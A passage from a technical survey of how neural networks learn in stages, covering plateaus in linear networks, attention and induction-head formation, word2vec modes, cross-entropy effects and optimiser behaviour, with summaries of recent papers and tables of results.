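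The right gates are not always easy to guess. In another task, a network had to report an object's properties, some of which depended on which of three contexts it was in. The gates that matched the ReLU network had one pathway that was always open and three that were each open in two contexts. The more obvious design, with one pathway for each context, learned too slowly. Jarvis and colleagues could recover the matching gates by clustering the activity of a trained ReLU network, but because this requires a trained network, it can explain a training run but not predict it. With a second hidden layer, the gated and ReLU networks had similar plateaus, but their timing varied between runs because the weights aligned with the modes at different times.

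The table compares what remains of the linear predictions in each case.

| Change | A plateau | Its length | Order of learning | One mode per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh activation | First one survives, later ones not guaranteed | Linear law holds for the first | Strongest mode grows first, later order uncertain | Only the first growth is sure to be rank one |
| Layers not exactly balanced | Survives if at least two layers start small | Linear law holds, counting only layers that start small | Unproved after the first escape | Unproved after the first escape |
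| Several nonlinear features, one output | Survives | Survives, with Γ as the mode strength | Linear parts of the features grow together | One linear mode, but several features |
| No linear correlation with the target | Survives, but a linear network never leaves it | Information exponent or leap replaces mode strength | Depends on how many new inputs each product adds | Fails, since a step can add a group of inputs |
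| Gates fixed and known | Survives | Follows from each pathway's correlations | Stronger modes first, other things being equal | Survives unless modes tie, as in parity |

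## Does attention learn in the same stages?

An attention head multiplies trainable matrices with no activation function between them, as a deep linear network does. It also contains a softmax, which a linear network lacks. The softmax affects which matrices grow first and can change what ends a plateau.

### Two products and a softmax

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention head scores how much position i should draw on position j by multiplying the list at i by a query matrix W_Q and the list at j by a key matrix W_K, then taking the dot product of the results. This score depends on the two matrices only through their product W_QᵀW_K. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 1 become weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The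 head then averages the lists using these weights and multiplies the result by a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, which also act only through their product.

If W_Q and W_K are tiny, the attention scores are close to zero and each of n positions gets a weight of about 1/n. The head then outputs an average of the tokens, multiplied by the value and output matrices, which are both small. The first correction to this average also contains W_Q and W_K, so it has four small matrices as factors and is far smaller. The value and output matrices can therefore start growing while the query and key matrices receive almost no gradient.

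*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) addresses this question for a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes. Its value matrix is followed by two feed-forward matrices with a tanh between them. If all the weights start at a small scale ε, the leading term of the loss contains only these three matrices. They grow like the matrices of a three-layer linear network, and the escape time is proportional to 1/ε. The query and key matrices hardly move during this stage, so the model can learn from which tokens a sequence contains but not from their order. Assuming that the other matrices then settle, Chen and Luo prove that the query and key matrices begin to train and approach a low rank.

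*Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds the same order in a model where only two matrices grow at first. The first stage takes time proportional to ln(1/ε), so both results fit the depth law for linear networks if we count only the matrices whose growth doesn't depend on the query and key.

### One drop or a staircase

Linear attention removes the softmax and uses the scores as attention weights. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) solved most of its training dynamics for one task. Each training sequence contains N example pairs, each with an input x (a list of D numbers) and an output y = w·x. The sequence ends with a new input x_q, and the model has to predict its output. Every sequence has a different random w, so the model has to work out w from the examples. Adapting to examples in the input without changing the model's weights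 is called in-context learning.

Many theoretical papers merge the query and key matrices of each head into one trainable matrix U. Head i then contributes vᵢβᵀUᵢx_q to the prediction, where vᵢ is a single number from the value matrix and β is the average of y times x over the examples. This is nonlinear in the sequence but linear in the D² products of an entry of β with an entry of x_q. With those products as inputs, the layer is exactly a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit per head.

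The network has one output and therefore one mode, so the loss drops once. If the weights start at scale ε, the drop comes after a time of about ln(1/ε)/‖Λ²‖, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the solution is a sigmoid, as in the standard linear case. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues also showed that the matrices Uᵢ of all the heads become nearly parallel, because the two layers of a product with one output can stay balanced only if the first has rank one.

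Actual transformers train the query and key matrices separately. In the simplest case, each head has one key vector kᵢ and one query vector qᵢ, and contributes vᵢ(β·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_q). This is a product of three trainable factors, and the single drop turns into a staircase. Each step occurs when one head grows and its key and query vectors align with the direction of greatest variance in the inputs that no other head has learned. For long sequences, if λ is the variance in that direction, the size v of each of the three factors follows

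dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − λv³).

Near zero, this is the equation for a linear network with three matrices and a mode of strength λ², so the escape time is 1/(λ²ε). Zhang and colleagues derived the equation by assuming, without proving, that the weights keep the pattern seen in simulations, but its numerical solutions matched the simulated weights very well.

Their main simulation used four input directions, 31 examples per sequence and four heads. The table shows the predicted losses, which start at 1, and the relative escape times.

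| Variance λ of the direction | Relative escape time, 1/λ² | Loss after learning it, 31 examples | Loss after learning it, very long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.14 | 0 |

The simulated plateaus were close to the predicted losses in all six runs.

At each plateau, the model performs principal component regression. It keeps only the parts of x_q along the directions learned so far and applies w to them. Suppose w is (1, 2, 3, 4) and x_q is (1, 1, 1, 1), measured along the four directions in the table. With a very long sequence, the model's prediction is 0 on the first plateau, then 1, 3 and 6 on the next three, and finally the correct answer, 10. At that point it is doing ordinary least-squares regression. Kunin and colleagues derived the same sequence with their procedure for dormant and active units,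 treating each head as a unit.

The merged and separate versions end with the same solution, and with enough heads they can represent the same functions, so the staircase must come from how the weights multiply each other. This makes it the clearest case of attention having plateaus for the reason the linear theory gives.

Training has fewer long plateaus when attention heads are wider. All the pairs of key and query vectors in a head share one value weight. Once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs get larger gradients and learn quickly. Simulations with eight input directions showed eight clear plateaus with one pair per head, four with two pairs and two with four pairs. Heads in ordinary transformers have many more pairs than this, so even where the theory applies, we should expect far fewer plateaus than there are directions to learn.

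Zhang and colleagues repeated both experiments with the softmax restored. The merged version again had one drop and the separate version had several, although training between the drops was slow rather than almost stationary. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) partly explains why. If the inputs are Gaussian and the sequence is extremely long, the softmax average becomes a linear function of the query, so results about linear attention also apply to softmax attention. This explanation is less helpful for language, where a head often has to pick out a particular token.

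### A staircase in the rank of the weights

Two years earlier, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, had proved that a staircase can occur with the softmax in place. To do this, they made every attention matrix diagonal and trained nothing else. Each diagonal entry of a query matrix then multiplies only the matching entry of the key matrix, and likewise for values and outputs. The model depends on its trainable weights only through products uᵢvᵢ, which obey

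duᵢ/dt = gᵢvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = gᵢuᵢ.

Here gᵢ measures how much the loss would fall if the product uᵢvᵢ increased. It can depend on all the other weights, but near a saddle point it is almost constant, so each pair grows exponentially at its own rate, as a mode does in a two-layer linear network. The first pair to become large changes the function the model computes, and so also changes the growth rates of all the other pairs.

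Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that when the starting scale α is tiny, each stage lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/α), and at most one new product becomes large at the end of it. The rank of either the query-key product or the value-output product therefore rises by at most one, in one head of one layer. A head's query-key products cannot become large before its value-output product does, because gᵢ is zero for them as long as the value-output product is zero. Chen and Luo later found the same order without diagonal matrices.

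The theorem assumes that no two pairs become large at the same time and that the weights settle at a stable point at each stage. The second assumption fails for losses such as cross-entropy if the weights can grow forever. The theorem also requires gradient flow and smooth activation functions. In a toy example with a single head, separate stages were already visible at α = 0.01.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in ordinary transformers by training image transformers and the language model GPT-2 with the Adam optimiser, full matrices and all layers trainable. They subtracted the starting value of each query-key and value-output product from its current value, and measured the stable rank of the difference, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable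 rank of about 1.2. The stable rank of the difference rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. In an image transformer, smaller starting weights gave lower ranks and made it easier to see the singular values emerge one after another.

These measurements agree with the theory but are only modest evidence for it. The rank can rise gradually without plateaus in the loss, and training can change weights by a low-rank matrix for other reasons, for example because the data have only a few strong directions.

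### What a transformer does while it waits

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined the internals of small transformers during a plateau. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first one, and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 15, the output begins 3, 8, 3. A transformer with one layer and one head can solve this perfectly, but its loss hardly changed for a long time and then fell suddenly.

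During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly but mostly repeated tokens in the rest of the output. The share of output tokens equal to the next one rose to about 0.8 in about the first 50 training steps. Over the same period, the model's representations of different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern existed before training, and both faded as performance improved. When Gopalani and Hu trained the model on a task whose correct answer was one token repeated throughout, its loss fell without a noticeable plateau.

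The attention map, which records how much each position draws on every other, improved earlier and more gradually than the loss. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention going to the numbers that each output depends on. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the whole run, with a clear increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. This resembles silent alignment, in which the network also changes internally before its loss does.

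To test whether attention caused the delay, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau and reduced the repetition, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged both. In another experiment, they fixed the query and key matrices, along with the token embeddings that feed them, at their final values from an earlier run. The rest of the model then learned quickly, with no significant plateau. When they instead fixed the feed-forward layers or the embeddings at their final values, a long plateau remained.

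Under the linear account, if every layer started equally small, supplying any one of them at full strength should shorten the wait considerably. Here only the attention map did so. Small weights could still explain this if the query and key matrices are the only ones whose combined effect starts small. That would fit Rawal and DeWeese's finding that only layers with small starting weights lengthen an escape. But the result would be the same if the correct attention map were hard to find for some other reason. Gopalani and Hu leave open why it forms so slowly.

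Their main experiments used linear attention, to rule out vanishing gradients from the softmax as the cause of the plateau. They found similar behaviour with softmax attention, with more layers and heads, and with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

Gopalani and Hu also examined saved checkpoints of language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between representations of successive generated tokens rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The symptoms therefore also occur early in the training of real language models, but because they did not intervene on the attention of these models, the checks do not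 show that slow attention causes a plateau there.

### The parts of an induction head

An induction head continues a repeated pattern, using information from a head in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, where the model should predict C. First, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. The induction head at the second B then attends to the position that records a preceding B and copies C to the output. Neither head would be much use for this task without the other.

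*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) separated these parts in a two-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The model soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which is right half the time. The loss then stayed flat until induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

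Their method, which they call clamping, supplies the correct result of one computation from the first training step, so the model only has to learn the others. They used it to identify three parts: copying information from the previous token, matching the current character with the earlier one, and copying the label to the output.

| Supplied from the start | What the model still had to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
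|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Sudden drop, lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token copying | Matching and label copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Label copying | Previous-token copying and matching | Short plateau, then a drop, about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token copying and label copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Label copying | Smooth and exponential |

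Singh and colleagues explain the pattern with a toy model that multiplies three vectors a, b and c. If the vectors are reduced to single numbers, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², the same as for a linear network with three matrices. From starting values of 0.01, the product abc takes about 100 units of time to get halfway to 1 if all three numbers can change, about 5 if c is fixed at 1, and 0.7 if b is also fixed at 1. The loss curve has a plateau in the first two cases but not in the third.

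The toy model gives the right shapes, but a, b and c stand for whole computations rather than weights. Matching requires the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and label copying requires the product of a value matrix and an output matrix. The plateau occurred because the parts were useful only together. Small weights inside the matrix products should have given each part its own plateau, but both parts learned almost exponentially when the other parts were in place, so the starting weights were evidently not small enough to cause the delay. The mathematics is similar, because each part receives little gradient while the others are missing, but larger starting weights would not necessarily remove the delay.

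In the same experiments, adding characters to the training set delayed the sudden drop by slowing the matching part, while adding possible labels delayed it by slowing label copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. Any one of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task alone, but it took longer than all eight together. Additional heads similarly shorten the plateaus in linear attention.

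### A plateau with a slight slope

Gibson, Cui and Reddy calculated the length of a plateau that ends when an induction head forms, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own transition probabilities, which the model has to infer from the sequence. The model first learns to predict each state according to how often that state has appeared in the sequence. After the plateau, it abruptly starts to use what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which requires an induction head.

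By exploiting the symmetry between the states, Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer until two numbers described most of the transition. One, δ, is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state. The other, β, is how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the state recorded by the first layer matches the current one. Both are zero on the plateau, where the loss is approximately

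L₀ − c₁β − c₂δ − κβδ.

If c₁ and c₂ were zero, this would have the same form as the loss of the two-weight linear network near its saddle point, and a model that started exactly at β = δ = 0 would never leave. A rough calculation gives zero for both, but a more careful one gives small positive values because each sequence is finite. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so training weakly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state.

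These small slopes set the length of the plateau. Both numbers grow from zero at a nearly steady rate, rather than in proportion to their size, until the softmax becomes strongly nonlinear and the loss falls steeply. If the model trains only on the last prediction in each sequence of length N, the plateau's length is proportional to N/ln N for large N. Going from 256 to 1,024 states makes it about 3.2 times longer. If the model trains on every prediction, the corresponding formula is 2N/(ln N)², and the same increase makes the plateau about 2.6 times longer. The linear theory would instead predict that the plateau's length depends on the starting weights.

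Gibson and colleagues checked this by replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence with a newly drawn one, which removes the direct slope for δ. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, while δ grew in proportion to time squared, because only the growing β made it grow. The predicted dependence on N also held in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without the first feed-forward block. This dependence relies on gradient descent and a simple way of encoding positions. Other optimisers and encodings have effects that the theory does not capture.

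This plateau has a product term, as in the linear theory, and two parts that work best together, as in the clamping experiments, but neither feature determines how long it lasts. The slopes come from statistical accidents of the task that point towards an induction head. They would be hard to guess from the loss curve, which looks like an ordinary escape from a saddle point.

Whether the plateau ends this way also depends on the number of chains in the training set. With fewer than about 94, the model memorises the chains and uses the sequence only to identify which one it is seeing. Close to this number, runs that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 iterations. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the model to memorise raised it tenfold. Gibson and colleagues conclude that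 whichever solution develops faster reduces the gradient for the other. In an aligned linear network with enough hidden units, by contrast, slower modes are still learned later.

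## Does language data supply modes that a linear model can learn in order?

Counts of how often words occur near each other supply such modes, and word2vec, a simple method for learning word vectors from text, learns them roughly one at a time. Next-token prediction fits the theory less well because its loss, cross-entropy, makes the growth of each mode depend on the others, and because much of the structure of language doesn't appear in counts of word pairs.

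### Word2vec as a linear network

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, gives every word a vector. It trains on pairs of words that occurred near each other in real text and on random pairs. For each pair, the model computes the dot product x of the two vectors. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ˣ) for a pair from the text and log(1 + eˣ) for a random one, so training raises x for words that often occur together and lowers it for words that don't. Word2vec has no activation function between the input word and the dot product, so it is a two-layer linear network with an unusual loss.

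In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replace each logarithm with the first terms of its power series around x = 0. Apart from constants, the two losses become x²/4 − x and x²/4 + x. They call the approximation quartic because x is a product of two weights, so x² has degree four in the weights.

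Let Pᵢⱼ be how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ how often they would if text were a random sequence of words. If genuine and random pairs have equal weight in the loss, the best dot product for the two words is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This is 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance, 0 for words that do so exactly as often as chance, and −2 for words that never do. Under the original loss, the best value is the pointwise mutual information, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), which is 1.10 in the first case and minus infinity in the last. Short vectors can't fit every pair of words, and a least-squares fit to the mutual information uses too much of their capacity on pairs that rarely occur together.

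Karkada and colleagues also weight each word pair by 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) so that very common words don't dominate the loss. The loss is then proportional to the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² over all pairs, plus a constant, where wᵢ is the vector of word i. This sum is the squared error of a two-layer linear network that uses the same matrix twice and has M as its target. They speculate that such reweighting plays the same role for text as whitening does for images.

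Since M is symmetric, each mode has the same input and output direction, a list with one number per word. The mode's strength is its eigenvalue λ. If the word vectors start aligned with the modes, their variance along each mode follows the usual sigmoid and gets close to λ after a time of about ln(λ/u₀)/λ, where u₀ is the starting variance along that mode. Karkada and colleagues derive the same curves for tiny random starting weights, though not with full rigour. From such a start, the vectors first turn towards the modes and then grow, which is the silent alignment that Martin and colleagues analysed.

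A model with d numbers per vector learns only the d strongest modes. Stopping a large model early therefore gives the same vectors, up to a rotation, as training a smaller one to the end. If an ability needs the fiftieth mode, it appears during training when the model learns that mode, and it appears with increasing model size when d reaches 50. Few other theoretical models connect jumps during training to jumps with model size so directly.

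### What a model learns first from Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues trained both versions on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. In the approximate version, the modes grew one after another and the loss fell in steps. The curves closely matched the formula even with the fairly large starting weights that word2vec normally uses. Ordinary word2vec behaved similarly, although its directions mixed a little during training.

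The leading directions correspond to broad topics. In word2vec, the words closest to the first direction include "jones", "scott" and "gary", which suggests biographies. Those closest to the second include "government", "council" and "national", and those closest to the third "adjacent", "located" and "built". The eleventh corresponds to war. By the hundredth, the closest words ("il", "northern", "di", "worker") have no obvious theme.

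The table compares the final vectors on two standard tests. One uses the vectors to fill in the missing word in an analogy, such as "queen" in "man is to woman as king is to queen." The other measures how closely the vectors' word similarities match human ratings.

| Method | Analogies solved | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Approximate version, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 |
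| Strongest modes of M, computed directly | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Strongest modes of the mutual information | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The third method, which involves no training, took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card and almost matched word2vec. This is strong evidence that M contains most of what word2vec learns.

The evidence for separate steps depends on the reweighting. Karkada and colleagues tested this change and the quartic approximation separately on another collection of text, with 41 million tokens. The approximation hardly affected how the modes grew, but the reweighting was responsible for their clean separation. Word2vec discards many occurrences of very common words, which has a similar effect to the reweighting, so the theory suits it unusually well. Nobody knows which modes the model learns, or when, without suitable weights.

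A model may develop an ability over several steps, even when the loss falls in clean steps. To complete analogies about verb forms, the model needs the difference between the vectors for forms such as "went" and "going" to be nearly the same for every verb. Karkada and colleagues found that a few strong modes supply most of this shared difference, while many weaker ones add noise. As the model learns more modes, the shared part first becomes clearer and then gets harder to distinguish from the noise. Accuracy can still stay high because the vectors also spread out, leaving fewer wrong answers near the right one.

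Pair counts also affect how large language models represent words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. When pair counts depend only on that time, the modes of their matrix are sine and cosine waves around the year. Each sine has the same strength as its matching cosine, and slower waves are stronger. If the months were the whole vocabulary, a linear model would learn the circle in one step and the faster waves later.

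The circle survived in word vectors of moderate length even after every sentence that mentions two months was removed, because many other words also vary with the season. The predicted shapes matched the internal representations of both word2vec and large language models. This supports the idea that pair counts shape what language models learn, but the models had already finished training, so the result gives little evidence about when the circle forms.

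### From pairs of words to contexts

A transformer turns the text before a token, called the context, into a vector. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the context vector with a vector for that token. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, simplify this by training the context vectors directly, as if the transformer could assign any vector to any context. The simplified model is a two-layer linear network with one input per distinct context, followed by a softmax.

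Language data can be described by a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise, minus the column's average. If 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 follow a context, the entries in its column are 0.98 for those 20 and −0.02 for the rest. After very long training, the singular vectors of this table approximately determine how the token and context vectors are arranged. The theory assumes that the token and context vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but language models use far fewer dimensions.

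In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest singular vector separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned these classes in a similar order, with the broad ones learned by epoch 20 and the finer ones between epochs 40 and 200.

The singular vectors were harder to interpret for ordinary text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built the table for samples of children's stories and Wikipedia articles, with 10,000 contexts each, and found that single directions usually had no clear meaning but combinations of them did. When they grouped tokens by whether their values were positive or negative along the first five to seven directions, they found groups for past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. If a linear model learned these directions one at a time, a category like past-tense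 verbs would become distinct only after the model had learned several of them.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) computes singular vectors for the Pile, the large text collection used to train the Pythia models. The vectors come from matrices whose entries are the probabilities that one short sequence of tokens follows another. The strongest mode for single tokens links sentence openers such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" mainly to a comma. With two tokens of context, one mode links "in order", "in response" and "were subjected" to the word "to", and another links an opening bracket and a Roman numeral to a closing bracket. Other modes involve line breaks.

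If "to" always followed n of the contexts and never followed any other, its mode would have a strength of √n, as in Gusev and colleagues' random-answer task. The actual strength of the "to" mode is 46.18, which would correspond to about 2,100 contexts. These strengths don't predict learning times because the calculation gives a rare context as much weight as a common one. Chen and Murfet suggest that models can hardly learn weak modes until they have learned strong ones, but they did not measure this. Such a dependence would be stronger than in an aligned linear network, where weak modes grow from the start but more slowly than strong ones.

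### What changes with cross-entropy

With squared error, modes grow independently from an aligned start because the error, the target minus the output, stays aligned with them. With cross-entropy, the error is the target minus the softmax of the output, and the softmax generally changes the output's singular vectors, so the modes mix even from an aligned start. Zhao and Thrampoulidis could therefore prove only for squared error that stronger modes are learned sooner, although they saw the same order in simulations with cross-entropy.

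Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, found a case where the directions stay fixed. The number of classes must be a power of two, and all classes equally common. Each mode then assigns a plus to half the classes and a minus to the other half. For four classes, the patterns are (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, +). When training starts from these modes, only their sizes change, but each mode's growth rate still depends on the sizes of the others.

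The table, calculated from their equations for four classes, shows how a mode still near zero changes when the other two have grown.

| Size of the other two modes | Relative growth rate of the third | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

With squared error, the rate would stay at 1. The third mode slows down because any two of the patterns already distinguish all four classes, leaving almost no error for it to correct. Garrod and colleagues prove that the third mode eventually catches up, but this can take arbitrarily long. The small remaining error slows learning even if the weights are large, so this plateau has a different cause from the one at the start of training.

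While all the modes are small, Garrod and colleagues' equations reduce to those for squared error, where each mode follows its own sigmoid, so the linear account of the first plateau still applies. They also prove that tiny random starting weights lead wide networks towards modes of equal size, which avoids the slow case in the table. But with equally common classes, all the modes have the same strength, so we can't tell from their solution whether cross-entropy preserves the order of learning when strengths differ, as they do in text. Even for squared error, Wendin and Altafini consider it unclear whether networks always learn coupled modes in sequence.

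With cross-entropy, the features of the data that matter also change during training. When the outputs are near zero, the softmax gives every token about the same probability. The error for each context is then roughly the true next-token distribution minus a uniform one, weighted by how common the context is. The first modes to grow therefore depend on how often each token follows each context, whereas the final directions in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model depend only on which tokens can follow which contexts.

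### Reweighting can remove the order

The same data can produce different modes if the loss weights the examples differently. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) shows this for a model with freely trained vectors and squared error. If some classes have R times as many examples as others and the loss is not reweighted, the mode that separates two common classes is √R times as strong as the mode that separates two rare ones. With R = 100, the network would take about ten times as long to separate the rare classes as the common ones.

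Giving the rare classes more weight makes the network learn both distinctions at the same time. It learns to tell common classes from rare ones about 13% later for R = 10, and never more than about 41% later. Each mode still rises abruptly, but they all rise at nearly the same time, so the loss no longer has widely separated steps.

Reweighting separated the modes in word2vec but brings them together here, so its effect on learning depends on the mode strengths it produces. Standard pretraining counts every token equally, so a linear model trained that way would learn about common words first, even if they carry little meaning.

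### Structure that pair counts miss

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". A table of word pairs can't represent this, because the sentence's structure determines which noun the verb agrees with. Karkada and colleagues (2025) note that predicting a token from a window of text requires a table with one dimension per position in the window. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of pairs has 100 million entries, and a table of four-word windows has 10¹⁶.

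Zhao and Thrampoulidis treat each context as a single input, which turns this back into an ordinary matrix. But then the model can't relate one context to another. If a context never occurs in training, its vector stays at its random starting value, so the model can't predict what follows a new sentence.

Plateaus can still occur when a model uses more than pairs of tokens. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) writes the gradient of cross-entropy as the average product of the prediction error and the effect of each weight on the model's scores. Suppose that "be" follows "to" 10% of the time overall but 40% of the time after "ought to". If a model uses only the last token and predicts 10% after every "to", its prediction is too low after "ought to" and too high on average after other uses of "to", and these errors cancel. If the effect of each weight on the scores also depends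 only on the last token, the gradient is zero, even though a longer context would give better predictions. This argument doesn't require a linear network or a singular value decomposition.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studied a complete sequence of such plateaus. Parley generated sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Each symbol turns into two or three symbols of the next level, so sentences have between 8 and 27 tokens and 1,872 possible tree shapes. There are more than 10¹⁶ 27-token sentences alone, far too many to memorise. GPT-2-style transformers had to predict the last token from the others, without access to the symbols that generated the tokens.

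The best method for this task is the inside-outside algorithm. Its inside pass works from short stretches of text up to longer ones, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch. The outside pass then works from longer stretches back to shorter ones, using the rest of the sentence to rule out readings that looked possible when a stretch was considered alone.

Parley calculated the losses at which plateaus should occur when the model predicts the end of the longest sentences. A uniform guess among eight tokens has a loss of 2.08. On the first plateau, the model uses the last two tokens before the missing one but doesn't distinguish cases where both belong to the same rule as the missing token from cases where they don't. His formula gives a loss of about 1.21 for his settings. Once the model identifies the three tokens before those two as a separate group, it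 can group the last two with the missing one, and the loss falls to 0.69. Lower plateaus follow as it learns the rules at higher levels. The transformers' loss curves agreed well with these values.

He then trained simple linear classifiers to read the hidden symbols from the models' activations. Each stage coincided with the appearance of the symbol it required. Early in training, the model made its predictions in the first few layers. Later, it identified the most abstract symbol by about the middle layer and used the remaining layers to refine its prediction, much like an inside pass followed by an outside pass. A three-layer transformer had not reached the final stage after about 10 million steps.

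Correlations still determine the order of learning here, as they do in a linear network. Parley attributes the stages to how strongly the last token correlates with different parts of the sentence. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues cite several studies in which language models also learned correlations between few tokens before those between many. But these correlations become useful through hidden symbols that the transformer has to discover, whereas a linear network's modes are available in the data from the start. Parley calculates only the heights of the plateaus, not how much training each stage requires. In a linear network, that would follow from the singular values and the starting weights.

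## Do the optimisers and starting weights used in practice remove the plateaus?

They remove some of the causes of plateaus. In linear models, the optimisers Adam and Muon make the waiting time almost independent of how small the starting weights are, and Muon also stops strong modes from being learned long before weak ones. Gradient noise has neither effect. Skip connections keep the waiting time from growing with the number of layers, but each layer still contains short products of matrices, which can still start small.

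### Noise that fades at the saddle point

In practice, each training step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the estimate noisy. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In a deep linear network, the noise along a mode shrinks as the mode gets weaker, so it gives the network less help in leaving a saddle point.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derive an equation for each mode, assuming whitened inputs and aligned, balanced weights. The gradient pushes the mode's strength u towards s at the rate given by the depth law. If the target outputs contain no noise, the size of the random term is that rate multiplied by √(2η/B), where η is the step size and B is the batch size. With η = 0.01 and B = 50, the random term is about 2% of the gradient's push over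 one unit of time, however close u is to zero.

In experiments with six matrices and five modes, SGD learned the modes in the same order as ordinary gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. Part of the delay probably arises because growth compounds near a saddle point, so uneven growth produces a smaller total increase than steady growth with the same average. For example, a weight that grows by 10% on each of two batches ends up 21% larger, while one that grows by 20% on the first and not at all on the second ends up 20% larger.

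The equation predicts the order in which the modes are learned much better than it predicts how long learning takes. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equation took about 30. The predicted order also held in networks whose weights were not exactly aligned or balanced.

Corlouer and colleagues also show that the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it, at 50% of full strength with two matrices and 60% with four. This is too late to predict the end of a plateau. When the targets are random, a mode keeps fluctuating around its full strength after the network has learned it. Language data should behave more like this case, since the same context can have many continuations.

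### Adam and the size of the gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If a gradient stays at 0.000001 for many steps, the first average and the square root of the second are both 0.000001, so the weight moves by the full learning rate, as it would if the gradient stayed at 1.

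Theorists often simplify Adam to sign descent, in which every weight moves at a fixed speed and the gradient determines only the direction. For a mode of strength 1 in a network with five matrices, reducing the starting weight from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the plateau a thousand times longer under gradient flow. Under sign descent at speed 1, the same change increases the time the weight takes to reach 1 from 0.90 to 0.99 units.

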